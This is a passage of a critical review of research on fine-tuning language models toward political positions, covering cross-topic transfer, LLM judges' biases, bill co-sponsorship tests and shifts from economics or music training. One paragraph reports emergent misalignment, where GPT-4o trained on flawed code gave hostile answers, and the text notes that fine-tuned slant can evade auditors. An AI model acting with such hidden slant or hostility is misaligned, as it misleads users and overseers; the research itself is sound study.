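To see how much data the effect requires, Chen and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 100, 500 or about 1,000 answers about gender and tested it on the economy, immigration and race. With 100 left-leaning answers, the model's scores on the economy and race approached −1, and more data changed them little. With 100 right-leaning answers, both scores moved well to the right, then moved further, but more slowly, as the training set grew. On immigration, 100 left-leaning answers brought the score to about −0.7, while 100 right-leaning answers barely changed it and the full right-leaning set moved it only modestly.

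They also mixed the 1,000 political answers with 52,000 examples from Alpaca, a general-purpose instruction dataset, and the model's positions still shifted substantially. Training on Alpaca alone moved the model somewhat to the left, so the fair comparison is with a model trained only on Alpaca. A comparison with the original Llama would overstate the effect of the left-leaning answers and understate that of the right-leaning answers.

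The paper's claim that larger models are easier to shift has less support. It is based on four models, and GPT-3.5, which shifted the most, differs from the others in many ways besides size. Llama-2-13B generally shifted less than the smaller Llama-2-7B, especially to the left.

### GPT-4 as both writer and judge

GPT-4 wrote the training answers and also labelled the fine-tuned models' outputs. Chen and colleagues considered the objection that the models may have learned phrasing that GPT-4 associates with one side. Many of GPT-4's right-leaning answers concede a point and then turn to merit or individual responsibility. A model could copy that pattern on any topic, and GPT-4 might label the result right-leaning even when the argument is balanced.

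The evidence offered for GPT-4's judgements is their agreement with those of people and other language models. Agreement was measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 180 answers, kappa between GPT-4 and each of the three human annotators was between 0.70 and 0.73. On a sample of 100 responses per topic, GPT-4's kappa was 0.82 with Llama-2-70B and 0.68 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Agreement was much weaker on neutral answers than on partisan ones.

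However, the 180 answers in the human check came from the dataset, so GPT-4 had written them to be left-leaning or right-leaning. Responses from a fine-tuned model may be harder to label. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average score of three LLM judges and human ratings on 100 model responses. The researchers deliberately drew these responses from the condition where the judges agreed least, so the correlation is probably on the low side.

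Agreement between judges doesn't show that their scores are accurate, because the judges can share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (2026) reports kappas of 0.84 to 0.91 between three judges from different companies. But on a scale where positive numbers mean left, the same judges gave an average of 15.5 to a deliberately balanced response, 50.1 to a clearly left-leaning one, and −62.3 to a clearly right-leaning one.

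A constant error of this kind cancels in a before-and-after comparison, but a judge's preference for its own way of writing does not. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of Mistral-7B on answers from GPT-4o and another on answers from Gemini 1.5, then had both source models choose between the two copies' responses. They measured how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the two judges' average for that student. If GPT-4o preferred its student 60% of the time and Gemini preferred that same student 40% of the time, the average would be 50%, and GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above it. The excess averaged 23.6% across both students and two benchmarks. Those students were trained with supervised fine-tuning, the method Chen and colleagues used, and the excess fell to 5.2% when DPO was used instead. For GPT-4o paired with Llama-3.3, it was close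 to zero.

Style accounts for part of this. When Li and colleagues rewrote the responses to neutralise their style, with a newer Gemini model as one of the judges, the excess for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. They measured judgements of quality, not political labels, so these percentages can't be applied to Chen and colleagues' scores. But a similar bias in political labels would make left-trained models score further left and right-trained models score further right. Comparing the two versions cancels general drift but would not remove this error.

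A test with different questions and a different judge therefore answers the objection best. Chen and colleagues gave their models the Political Compass Test, which has human-written statements, and scored the responses with both the test's own rule and Claude 3 Sonnet. By the test's rule, both models moved towards the libertarian left after left-leaning training and towards the authoritarian right after right-leaning training, whatever the topic. By Claude's labels, GPT-3.5 moved right by 0.63 to 0.89, while Llama moved left by 0.52 to 0.71 but right by only 0.03 to 0.34, below the average of 0.54 in the off-topic cells of the grid.

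*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* found that models drifted after unpolitical training, but that drift cannot easily explain why the left-trained and right-trained versions moved apart. There is therefore good evidence that training on one topic shifts models in the intended direction on other topics. The size of the shift is less certain, particularly for Llama's moves to the right.

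### Opinions on request

Before each question, the prompt asked the model for a response reflecting "a distinct political ideology" and aligned with a leaning such as right, left or neutral. It also told the model to take a position on a political issue of its choice, although a specific question followed. The near-even split in the starting Llama's immigration responses may simply reflect which side it picked when the prompt told it to pick one.

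Chen and colleagues thus measured a change in the stance elicited by one instruction, and a model's stance depends on how the prompt is worded. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics and found that their positions changed systematically with politically loaded terms, slanted premises and the user's stated ideology. A fine-tuned model might keep its new position under all of these conditions or only a few. Testing the trained models with a neutral prompt, or with none, would have shown how much of the shift depends on the instruction.

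The type of task hardly changed either, since the training and the main test both used opinion questions. The Political Compass Test differs slightly because the model responds to a statement, but the response is still a political view. Paschalides and colleagues similarly criticise earlier research for fine-tuning models only on political question-answering. The grid is good evidence of topic transfer, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a model trained on opinions about race would summarise a report on policing differently.

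### Later work on newer models

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with IdeoINST on four newer models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained each one on right-leaning answers about one topic and summarised its shifts on the other five as a root mean square error,

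$$R = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{i}\big(S_i^{\text{fine-tuned}} - S_i^{\text{starting}}\big)^2}$$

where $i$ runs over the five untrained topics. If all five scores moved by 0.5, $R$ would be 0.5. Averaged over the six training topics, it was 0.63 for Llama-3.1-8B, between 0.5 and 0.6 for the Qwen models and 0.38 for Llama-3.2-3B. The same calculation on Chen and colleagues' results for Llama-2-7B gives 0.69, so the newer models are not immune.

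Squaring the shifts removes their direction, but the starting scores can help recover it. After training on crime, Llama-3.1-8B had an $R$ of 0.85. It already leaned left on the other topics, so moving all the way to −1 on every one of them would have produced an $R$ of only 0.50. At least some of the movement must therefore have been to the right.

This replication shares several weaknesses with the original. The prompt again asks for a response with a political leaning. The judge, GPT-4o mini, comes from the same family as the model that wrote the training answers. It has to label every response left or right, so a slight change in a balanced response could flip the score from −1 to 1.

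Zhang and colleagues add a possible explanation for why a model's answers shift together across topics. They ran the left-trained and right-trained versions of a model on the same text and looked for the neurons, the individual units inside the network, whose activity differed most. Most of the neurons they flagged for one topic were flagged for all six. When they copied the activity of these shared neurons from a right-trained model into the starting model, its answers shifted to the right across topics. Copying the activity of neurons specific to one topic mainly affected answers on that topic.

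Freezing the shared neurons during training reduced the spread. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average $R$ fell from 0.63 to 0.42, while the shift on the trained topic remained. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not reduce the spread. The paper reports a reduction of about 20%, but its tables show proportional falls of a third to two-fifths. More than half of the off-topic shift remained, so these neurons are at most part of the mechanism.

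Graham and colleagues also found transfer between topics with a different dataset, after training GPT-4.1 on economics alone. But training on a narrow dataset does not always push a model towards one side. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B to favour either coastal or southern American teams, expecting the coastal version to become more liberal and the southern version more conservative. Both versions changed their political answers, but without a clear partisan direction.

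## Five political positions tested by ranking, questionnaire and bill votes

Chen and colleagues varied the topic between training and testing but hardly varied the task. In *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?* (2025), Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos also varied the task. They trained three open models, Phi-2, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, towards each of five American political positions, then had the 15 trained models rank statements, answer questionnaires and decide which bills in Congress to co-sponsor. This design tests cross-task consistency better than any earlier one, but the results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests.

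The five positions are progressive left, left wing, centre, right wing and conservative right. The progressive left wants systemic change at once, and the left wing wants much the same change in stages. The centre looks for measures that both parties could accept. The right wing holds mainstream conservative views with some flexibility. The conservative right puts ideological purity first and would, for instance, reject any amnesty for undocumented immigrants.

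### Placing 447 politicians by co-sponsorship

To train a model towards a position, Paschalides and colleagues needed text from people who hold it. They used 250,760 statements by 447 politicians on 65 topics from OnTheIssues.org, a website that collects politicians' stated views. Party membership alone could not separate a progressive from a more cautious Democrat, so they distinguished the politicians by their behaviour in Congress.

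When a member of Congress introduces a bill, other members can sign it as co-sponsors. GovTrack, a website that follows Congress, built an ideology score from these signatures. The score placed members with similar co-sponsorship patterns next to each other on the scale, according to Ballotpedia's *GovTrack's Political Spectrum & Legislative Leadership ranking*.

The calculation starts with a square table $P$ that has one row and one column for each member. The entry $P_{ij}$ is the number of times member $i$ co-sponsored a bill introduced by member $j$, and $P_{ii}$ is the number of bills that member $i$ introduced. Singular value decomposition then rewrites the table as

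$$P = U S V^{T}$$

which amounts to a sum of simple patterns, in order of how much of the table each one accounts for. Take an invented Congress of two Democrats and two Republicans, who have introduced ten bills each. Members co-sponsor eight bills from their party colleague and two from each opponent:

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & 8 & 2 & 2 \\ 8 & 10 & 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 & 10 & 8 \\ 2 & 2 & 8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

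The strongest pattern, with a singular value of 22, gives all four members the same number and reflects general activity. The second pattern, with a singular value of 14, gives the two Democrats one sign and the two Republicans the other. In real data, the second pattern usually matches the left-right spectrum, with members who often sign the other party's bills falling in between. The method uses each member's value in this pattern as the ideology score, on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right).

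Paschalides and colleagues divided the scores into five groups with k-means clustering. The procedure starts with five provisional centres, assigns each politician to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. The boundaries between the groups were 0.22, 0.39, 0.64 and 0.85. Kamala Harris, with a score of 0.066, is in the progressive left group.

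The groups agreed well with GovTrack's labels, scoring 0.82 on the Fowlkes-Mallows index, where 1 means identical groupings. But GovTrack's labels also rest on co-sponsorship, so this agreement can't show that the groups fit the definitions of the five positions. Co-sponsorship records whose bills a member signs. A Democrat who signs only Democrats' bills will score far to the left whether those bills are radical or timid, and the score doesn't directly measure pace or willingness to compromise.

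Each statement is also labelled with its speaker's position, whatever its content. The paper's sample of Joe Biden's statements on abortion includes one from 2019 that unequivocally supports abortion rights and one from 2007 that women should be free to choose but without federal funding, and both would get the same label. Some of the training text for neighbouring positions is therefore probably interchangeable, which limits how well any model could learn to distinguish those positions.

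### Four training tasks, two stages

Two of the four training tasks used the statements. For question answering, GPT-4o rewrote each statement as a first-person opinion, and GPT-4 wrote a matching neutral question. For example, "Abolish the death penalty" became an answer beginning "I believe", paired with a question about the speaker's stance on the death penalty. After cleaning, there were 21,818 pairs, with the most for the progressive left (6,843) and the fewest for the centre (2,093).

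For the ranking task, the researchers assembled sets of five statements on the same narrow subject, with one statement from each position. They scored each set by how well it spread the positions out:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\,c(q_i, q_j)$$

Here $q_1$ to $q_5$ run from progressive left to conservative right, and $c$ is a separate language model's estimate of the probability that two statements contradict each other. The weight $w_{ij}$ is −1 for neighbouring positions and otherwise equals the number of steps between them, so a contradiction between the two extremes adds four times its probability to the score, while one between neighbours lowers the score. A program then swapped statements at random and kept every swap that raised the score, which produced 2,362 sets. For a given position, the correct ranking puts that position's own statement first and orders the other four by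 the same contradiction scores. A language model therefore supplied most of the answer key for the ranking task, and no human judged whether a progressive would rank the statements that way.

The manifesto task asked the model to fill blanks in sentences from party manifestos, 819 from the Democrats and 718 from the Republicans. No party manifesto represents the American centre, so GPT-4o wrote 800 centrist sentences. In the bill task, the model read bills and listed their subjects. The Congressional Research Service had labelled the subjects of the 3,264 bills. The correct labels are the same for a progressive as for a conservative, so the task contains no political stance, though it can teach a model to read bills.

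The researchers trained each starting model in two stages. In the first, they used the manifestos, the bills and question answering, including left- and right-leaning material from Chen and colleagues' IdeoINST, to produce a broad left, a broad right and a centre version. In the second, they used question answering and ranking to train the left version further into a progressive-left and a left-wing model, and the right version into a right-wing and a conservative-right model. Any difference between the two left models, or between the two right models, therefore comes from the second stage.

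### Three conditions and a missing one

Every test ran under three conditions. The prompted condition used the starting model, with the political position named in the prompt. The fine-tuned condition used the trained model without naming the position, and the combined condition used the trained model with the position named.

A standing instruction also told the models that they had a strong and unwavering political ideology and must answer from it alone. The instruction did not name the ideology, so in the fine-tuned condition the position had to come from the training. But the instruction also prompted every stance in the experiment, so the results don't show what the models would do for a user who wanted a news report summarised.

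The comparison omits the plain starting model, so the shift as this reference defines it can't be calculated. That would require testing, say, Llama-3 under the same instruction but with no label and no training. The results show only how training compares with a prompt. Since most starting models lean left, an unlabelled Llama-3 told to express a strong ideology might already have answered much like the left-wing version.

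### Ranking five statements

Paschalides and colleagues kept back 20% of the ranking data for the test. They measured agreement between two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of statements and $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of statement $i$. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly reversed ones give −1. The Paschalides and colleagues conference poster works through a set about health care, here in paraphrase.

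| Statement | Progressive-left rank | Conservative-right rank | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care should be affordable and accessible | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Against Obamacare and for private insurance | 5 | 1 | 16 |
| For accessible and affordable health care | 2 | 5 | 9 |
| For universal not-for-profit health care | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Against any federal takeover of health care | 4 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 38, so

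$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 38}{5 \times 24} = -0.9$$

which is close to complete disagreement. The example also illustrates a problem with the material. The statements in the first and third rows have almost the same content, although one came from a centrist and the other from a left-wing politician. Swapping two statements with adjacent ranks in an otherwise perfect list lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, even when the order of the two has no political meaning.

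The published grids do not match the paper's description of them as correlations between models trained towards different positions. If they did, every diagonal cell would compare a model with itself and equal exactly 1, and the correlation of position A with position B would equal that of B with A. The diagonal cells actually range from 0.14 to 0.78, and the two correlations usually differ. Most likely, one axis lists the models and the other lists the answer keys. That would also explain why Paschalides and colleagues treat a rise from 0.32 to 0.63 in Phi-2's conservative-right cell as better alignment with the target.

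If so, the cells on the diagonal measure how well each model reproduces the ranking for its own position. Compared with prompting, fine-tuning raised the average score across the five positions from 0.26 to 0.39 for Phi-2 and from 0.28 to 0.47 for Mistral. Llama-3's average fell from 0.57 to 0.50, even though it had been trained directly on this task. Fine-tuned Llama-3 did much better than the prompted version on the conservative right (0.78 against 0.42) but much worse on the progressive left (0.41 against 0.72) and the centre (0.28 against 0.58). Llama-3 was the best of the three at following the label, so training on noisy answers could lower its score the most.

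The claim that fine-tuning sharpens the difference between neighbouring positions is harder to assess, because the paper counts movement in both directions as success. It treats a lower correlation between Phi-2's progressive-left and left-wing positions as clearer separation, but a higher correlation between Mistral's two positions on the right as stronger alignment. For Llama-3's two positions on the left, the main text reports a slight rise in correlation, while the appendix reports a fall from 0.77 to 0.51. The significance marks are also hard to interpret, since a correlation of 0.01 is marked $p < 0.001$ in one grid and a correlation of 0.57 is unmarked in another.

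### Questionnaires separate three groups

For the questionnaire test, the models answered the Political Compass Test, the Political Coordinates test, the Nolan test and the World's Smallest Political Quiz. Paschalides and colleagues used ANOVA to compare the average scores of the five positions, followed by Tukey's test, which compares every pair of groups and corrects for the number of comparisons.

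Fine-tuning succeeded most clearly on the questionnaires. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, the progressive-left models scored 2.44 points to the left of the centrist ones when prompted and 7.38 points to the left after fine-tuning. On Political Coordinates, which runs from −100 to 100, the gap between progressive left and conservative right grew from 4.2 points, which was not significant, to 28.5. On the two short quizzes, only the fine-tuned models differed significantly from one another.

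Neighbouring positions on the same side of the spectrum remained hard to tell apart after fine-tuning. On the Political Compass, the economic gap between the conservative right and the right wing was 1.9 points ($p = 0.17$), and the gap between the two left-hand positions was 1.0 ($p = 0.52$). The centre did differ significantly from both the left wing and the right wing. On the Nolan test, the left wing was likewise clearly separate from the centre but not from the progressive left. On this evidence, training produced three distinguishable positions, the same three that the first training stage set out to create. The second stage, which was meant to turn these into five, had no reliable effect on the questionnaire results.

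The 1.9-point gap is not significant but could still be real, and it is larger than the 0.4 points that prompting produced. Paschalides and colleagues treat the falling p-values as a sign of improvement. That is a fair reading of the trend, but it doesn't show that a user could tell the neighbouring models apart.

The paper's example response from a conservative-right Phi-2 model, on the social acceptance of transgender people, suggests why. The position's definition calls for rigid stances and no compromise, but the model called acceptance "somewhat bad", added that the matter needed careful consideration, and picked the fourth of five options. It took the expected side, but with the moderation that the paper assigns to the right wing rather than the conservative right.

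The extremely small p-values for the whole set of positions, down to about $10^{-33}$, should be interpreted with some caution. The models ran at temperature 0, so repeated runs of the same model would give almost the same answers, and treating them as separate observations would make any difference look very certain. Paschalides and colleagues mention multiple runs to ensure consistency but report no error bars, so it is unclear how much the scores vary between training runs. Questionnaires also have general weaknesses, including the one Rozado raises in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, that forced answers differ from ordinary use.

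Adding the label to the fine-tuned models changed little. On Political Coordinates, the difference between the two positions on the right went from 4.9 points to −8.4, but neither difference was significant.

### Co-sponsoring 1,000 bills

In the last and most original test, each model received 1,000 bills and decided whether to co-sponsor each one. According to the poster, the bills came from the Congresses of 2017 to 2024. The prompt contained the bill's title, text, policy area, subjects and sponsor's party. Paschalides and colleagues then treated the model as one more member of Congress and calculated its ideology score from its co-sponsorships.

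To judge the result, they compared it with the scores of real members at the same position:

$$z = \frac{\text{model's score} - \text{members' mean}}{\text{members' standard deviation}}$$

A positive $z$ means the model is to the right of the average real member at its position, and a negative $z$ means it is to the left. In the paper, a value between −1 and 1 counts as good alignment. The table shows the published values, rounded, and how many in each row are in that range.

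| Model and condition | Progressive left | Left wing | Centre | Right wing | Conservative right | Within ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, prompted | −0.24 | −1.51 | 0.32 | 1.40 | 0.91 | 3 |
| Phi-2, fine-tuned | 1.32 | 1.25 | 0.43 | 2.34 | 1.18 | 1 |
| Phi-2, both | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 2.53 | 1.18 | 3 |
| Mistral, prompted | −0.71 | −2.67 | −0.47 | 1.72 | 1.18 | 2 |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 1.12 | 0.66 | 1.29 | 0.96 | −0.55 | 3 |
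| Mistral, both | −0.13 | −0.86 | 0.71 | 2.54 | 1.10 | 3 |
| Llama-3, prompted | −0.92 | −2.33 | −1.71 | 2.44 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Llama-3, fine-tuned | 1.74 | −0.81 | 0.33 | −1.17 | −0.48 | 3 |
| Llama-3, both | 1.77 | −0.82 | 0.37 | −1.41 | −0.61 | 3 |

Prompting and fine-tuning each meet the rule in 7 of 15 cases, and the combination meets it in 9. These counts do not support the paper's statement that fine-tuning "consistently outperforms" prompting on this test. Fine-tuning brought the model closer to real members in 8 of 15 comparisons and moved it further away in 7. But the average absolute distance fell from 1.30 to 1.04, because fine-tuning corrected some of the largest errors, such as Mistral's −2.67 for the left wing.

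Fine-tuning moved Phi-2's centrist model further from the real members, although the paper presents it as its first example of improvement. The model's $z$ rises from 0.275 to 0.375 in the text and from 0.32 to 0.43 in the table.

The published table also marks each model with a tick or a cross, but these marks do not follow the rule. For example, Phi-2's fine-tuned progressive-left model has a tick at 1.32, while its prompted right-wing model has a cross at 1.40. The marks match another column, which gives the share of real members whom the model outranks. Every model between the 15th and 96th percentiles has a tick, and every model below the 2nd or above the 98th has a cross. By this looser standard, a model fails only if it is more extreme in one direction than nearly all the real members at its position.

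There are at least two other reasonable ways to judge a model's score. One is to check whether it falls between the dividing lines for the model's position. The other is to compare it with the averages and standard deviations for real members in the paper's appendix. Those figures cover four of the five positions and do not reproduce the published $z$ values. For instance, the appendix gives an average of 0.114 for progressives, while the $z$ values imply about 0.16.

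| Yardstick | Prompted | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ between −1 and 1, as published | 7 of 15 | 7 of 15 | 9 of 15 |
| Tick in the published table | 8 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Score within the position's own band | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| $z$ recalculated from the appendix | 11 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

Fine-tuning does clearly better than prompting on the ticks but clearly worse on the bottom two rows. One of the 13 prompted successes, Llama-3's left-wing score of 0.222, is only just inside its band, but counting it as a failure would not change the order. The comparison between fine-tuning and prompting therefore depends on the choice of measure, which the paper does not justify.

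The order of the positions is much more robust. In all nine rows of the table of $z$ values, the underlying ideology scores run in order from progressive left to conservative right. The three fine-tuned sets produced this order with no label in the prompt, and a random ordering of five positions would be correct only one time in 120. Training on statements, manifestos and rankings evidently shifted the decisions about bills in the intended direction.

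Fine-tuning drew the positions closer together in the bill votes than prompting did, although it had pushed them further apart on the questionnaires. The distance between Phi-2's two extreme positions in the votes was 0.72 with prompting and 0.65 after fine-tuning. For Mistral it fell from 0.76 to 0.56, and for Llama-3 from 0.76 to 0.53. After fine-tuning, Llama-3's two left-hand positions were only 0.014 apart. Paschalides and colleagues write that the fine-tuned Llama-3 overestimates how extreme the progressive left and the right wing are, but its scores for both positions lie on the centre's side of the real members' averages.

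### The sponsor's party

Voting is also the test where a shortcut would work best, because the prompt names the sponsor's party. The ideology score depends entirely on whose bills a member signs, so a model that signed every Democrat's bill and no Republican's would score far to the left, regardless of the bills' content. A model could get a more moderate score by following the sponsor's party less strictly. Paschalides and colleagues suggest that the party cue helps explain why adding the label improved some of the fine-tuned models' votes.

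Real members of Congress are less predictable. Dobson and Lollis (2026) use co-sponsorship to measure how often members support the other party's bills and attract support from that party for their own. A member's co-sponsorship therefore carries information beyond party. Repeating the test with the sponsor's party removed, or switched on half of the bills, would show whether a model's co-sponsorship does too.

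The models also appear to have signed far more bills than real members do. Dobson and Lollis count more than 2.4 million co-sponsorship decisions on 147,669 bills between 1983 and 2024, or about 16 per bill. Congress has 435 voting members in the House and 100 in the Senate, so a typical member signs only a small share of bills. The appendix to the voting experiment lists values for the first pattern in the decomposition, which mostly reflects activity. In 34 of 36 cases, the model's value is above the average for real members at its position. A score designed for selective signers may not accurately place a model that signs most bills.

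### Overlap between training and tests

The experiment includes several tasks, but most were used in both training and testing. The models were trained on ranking, and only the particular sets of statements were new in the test. Those sets drew on the same pool of statements as the question-answering data, so a progressive-left model may have ranked a statement first because it had already learned to give that statement as an answer. The questionnaires add fixed options and some new subjects, but the models had already been trained to answer political questions, and the researchers administered the questionnaires with their question-answering prompt.

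Deciding on bills is the main task that was new to the models. Their training included reading legislation, possibly including some of the test bills, but no training task required them to support or reject a bill. The voting results are therefore the paper's best evidence of task transfer. They are also its least favourable results for fine-tuning, as one would expect if part of the success on the other two tests came from practice. An equally possible explanation is that the party cue helped the prompted models more, because they could match the label in their instructions to the sponsor's party.

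A fairer test of transfer would leave one task out of training at a time. The researchers could train a model on only question answering and manifestos, then compare its rankings with those of a model also trained on ranking. The difference would measure how much of the ranking score comes from familiarity with the format.

The paper also has no statistic connecting one model's results across the three tests. Ranking yields correlations, the questionnaires yield positions on several scales, and voting yields $z$ values. Paschalides and colleagues analyse each test separately before concluding that fine-tuned models did better "across all tasks". Combining the tests properly requires shared units, but a rough comparison by starting model is still informative. For ranking, the table below gives the average correlation with the position's own answer key (higher is better), assuming that is what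 the diagonal cells show. For voting, it gives the average distance from real members (lower is better).

| Starting model | Ranking, prompted | Ranking, fine-tuned | Voting, prompted | Voting, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 1.30 |
| Mistral | 0.28 | 0.47 | 1.35 | 0.92 |
| Llama-3 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.91 |

Only Mistral improved at both ranking and voting. Phi-2 became better at ranking and worse at voting, and Llama-3 did the reverse. This fits the paper's judgement that Mistral was the most successful of the three, but not its broader claim. Even Mistral was not consistent in every position. Its fine-tuned progressive-left model followed the progressive ranking more closely than the prompted one did (0.57 against 0.32), but its votes were closer to the centre (0.227 against 0.121).

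### Belief or mimicry

The published version's title contrasts adopted beliefs with superficial mimicry. The earlier preprint reported the same results under a more modest title about subtle manipulation. According to the poster, prompting a model by telling it that it is a progressive chatbot produces mimicry, a superficial adoption of the position without deep understanding. Fine-tuned models supposedly go further, because they express the position without a label and gain little when one is added.

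The evidence supports the first half of that argument. The fine-tuned models took the intended side in the questionnaires and the votes even when the prompt didn't name it, so the position must have come from their changed parameters. The second half is less secure, because adding the label raised Mistral's average ranking correlation from 0.47 to 0.58 and moved the votes of the progressive-left Mistral model most of the way back to where prompting alone had put them. Paschalides and colleagues rely partly on finding no significant difference between fine-tuned models with and without the label, but with so few models, such a test could miss a fairly large effect.

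Even complete success would not settle the choice in the title. The training data consist largely of politicians' first-person opinions, and a model that learns to reproduce them is mimicking by design. Storing a position in the parameters makes the mimicry more permanent but doesn't make the position a belief. It also removes the need for an instruction that a user or an auditor could notice, which is reason enough to worry about manipulation.

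If "belief" has a testable meaning here, it is probably that the model uses the position to decide cases unlike those it trained on, including cases where nobody asks for its politics. The bill votes are the closest test of this. They preserved the order of all five positions, which is some evidence of belief, but the test included a party label on every bill and an instruction to be ideological. If the order held without the labels and the instruction, it would be much harder to describe the result as mimicry.

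## Political shifts after training on economics, music and workplace advice

In the bill votes, as in most of the experiments so far, both the training material and the test were openly political. Graham and colleagues used training material with much less political content. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on sets of 50 to 200 answers about economics, music or office life, then asked it about crime, medicine, the environment and holidays. The training answers were measured in tone, factually defensible and mild enough to pass a content filter. A company might use similar data to fine-tune a model for its finance or personnel department without any political aim.

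The idea came from a finding about harmful training data. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The trained model gave harmful or hostile responses to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, such as what to do when bored, while the original model gave none. They call this emergent misalignment. The same code did not have this effect when users in the training examples asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching, so the apparent intent behind the answers seems to matter. The cause "remains contested", according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026). *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers evidence for one possible cause, a persona already latent in the starting model. The effect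 may also be fragile, since *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found it highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data.

### Answers with a side but no slogans

The main datasets are based on 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. One question asks for the best tax base for raising revenue. The right-leaning answer is that taxes on capital damage investment, so it is better to tax consumption. The left-leaning answer is that wealth is concentrated at the top, so capital gains should be taxed like other income. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. All three use the dry style of an academic economist. Tax policy is political, but the answers name no party, and Graham and colleagues used keyword filters and manual review to exclude other subjects.

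Two variants test whether the style matters. The first is the same answers rewritten in the friendly tone of a chat assistant, with the content unchanged. The second is a more realistic set of 62 questions on business and finance topics such as pricing and revenue forecasts.

The music datasets also come in pairs. In the first pair, both datasets use the same 100 casual questions about songs and artists, but one answers as a conservative, working-class American who likes country music and the other as a progressive who listens to pop, indie and hip-hop. The second pair uses 150 questions about musical taste, answered in one dataset by a classical-music snob and in the other by someone who thinks all music is worth hearing, neither of whom has any obvious politics.

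The workplace dataset has 50 answers in the style of a human-resources consultant. One answer, about an employer who wants everyone back in the office five days a week, warns that such rules burden carers and disabled employees. Graham and colleagues count the slant in this dataset as incidental to the task. This understates the slant, because another answer tells a manager that using a colleague's chosen pronouns is a baseline of respect, a recognisable position in an American political dispute. The dataset also has no right-leaning or neutral version for comparison.

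The models kept their general ability after training. The starting model solved 94.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, and every model trained on economics, music or workplace advice scored within one percentage point of that.

### Breadth

Graham and colleagues grouped their test questions into ten categories with some ideological content, from criminal justice to cultural taste, and eight everyday ones, such as food and daily life. A judge scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left), so a negative shift here means a move to the right. The shift for a category $k$ is the average of the shifts on its $n$ questions:

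$$\bar{\Delta}_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{p}\text{shift}_k(p)$$

Breadth is the range of categories in which the shift differs significantly from zero.

By this measure, the economics training shifted both versions significantly in all ten ideological categories. The right-leaning version moved right by between 0.13 (cultural taste) and 0.32 (criminal justice), and the left-leaning version moved left by between 0.15 and 0.23. The table gives the average shift over the ten categories, calculated from the published values.

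| Training data | Right-coded | Left-coded | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic tone | −0.20 | +0.19 | −0.05 |
| Economics, assistant tone | −0.13 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Business and finance | −0.13 | +0.15 | −0.01 |
| Country against pop and hip-hop | −0.22 | +0.15 | – |
| Classical against all music | −0.03 | +0.16 | – |

The paper's own headline averages for academic economics are slightly smaller, at −0.19 and +0.17, perhaps because they include extra categories in which little should change. On this measure, the workplace model shifted by +0.15, about 90% of the left-leaning economics model's shift, after training on a quarter as many examples.

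The model trained on country-music answers also moved right in all eight everyday categories, significantly in seven. It is less clear what a right-wing view of food or daily routine would be, and scores on those topics depend on what the judge associates with each side. Political scores barely moved on the negative control, a set of 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills.

GPT-4.1 was also the judge, so it scored fine-tuned copies of itself. The confidence intervals cover only the variation between questions. Each dataset produced one final model, so it is unknown how much a second training run on the same answers would differ.

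### The balanced model moved right

The academic version moved right in all ten categories, although its balanced economics answers should not have changed the model's politics. The shifts were small, mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, but reached 0.10 on the environment and 0.11 on criminal justice. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with the starting model.

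A simpler reading is that the model moved right because it started slightly to the left and learned to give balanced answers. On economics questions kept out of the training, the starting model scored 0.54 and the balanced model scored 0.50, exactly the middle of the scale.

A third possibility is that fine-tuning removes part of the starting model's character, whatever the training content. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, trained models to show 24 mostly unpolitical traits, such as cooperation or power-seeking, and measured how training on each trait changed the other 23. They also trained on three neutral datasets that targeted no trait. For Qwen3.5-9B, neutral training shifted the traits about half as much as targeted training typically shifted the traits it didn't target. Across their runs, the model tended to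 drift back towards its base version, from before its developers trained it to be an assistant. If assistant training gave GPT-4.1 some of its left lean, any fine-tuning might push it to the right.

Under all three readings, the balanced model is a better reference point than the starting model. Relative to the balanced model, training on right-leaning economics moved the model by −0.15 and training on left-leaning economics moved it by +0.25, so the shifts lose the near-symmetry of the headline figures.

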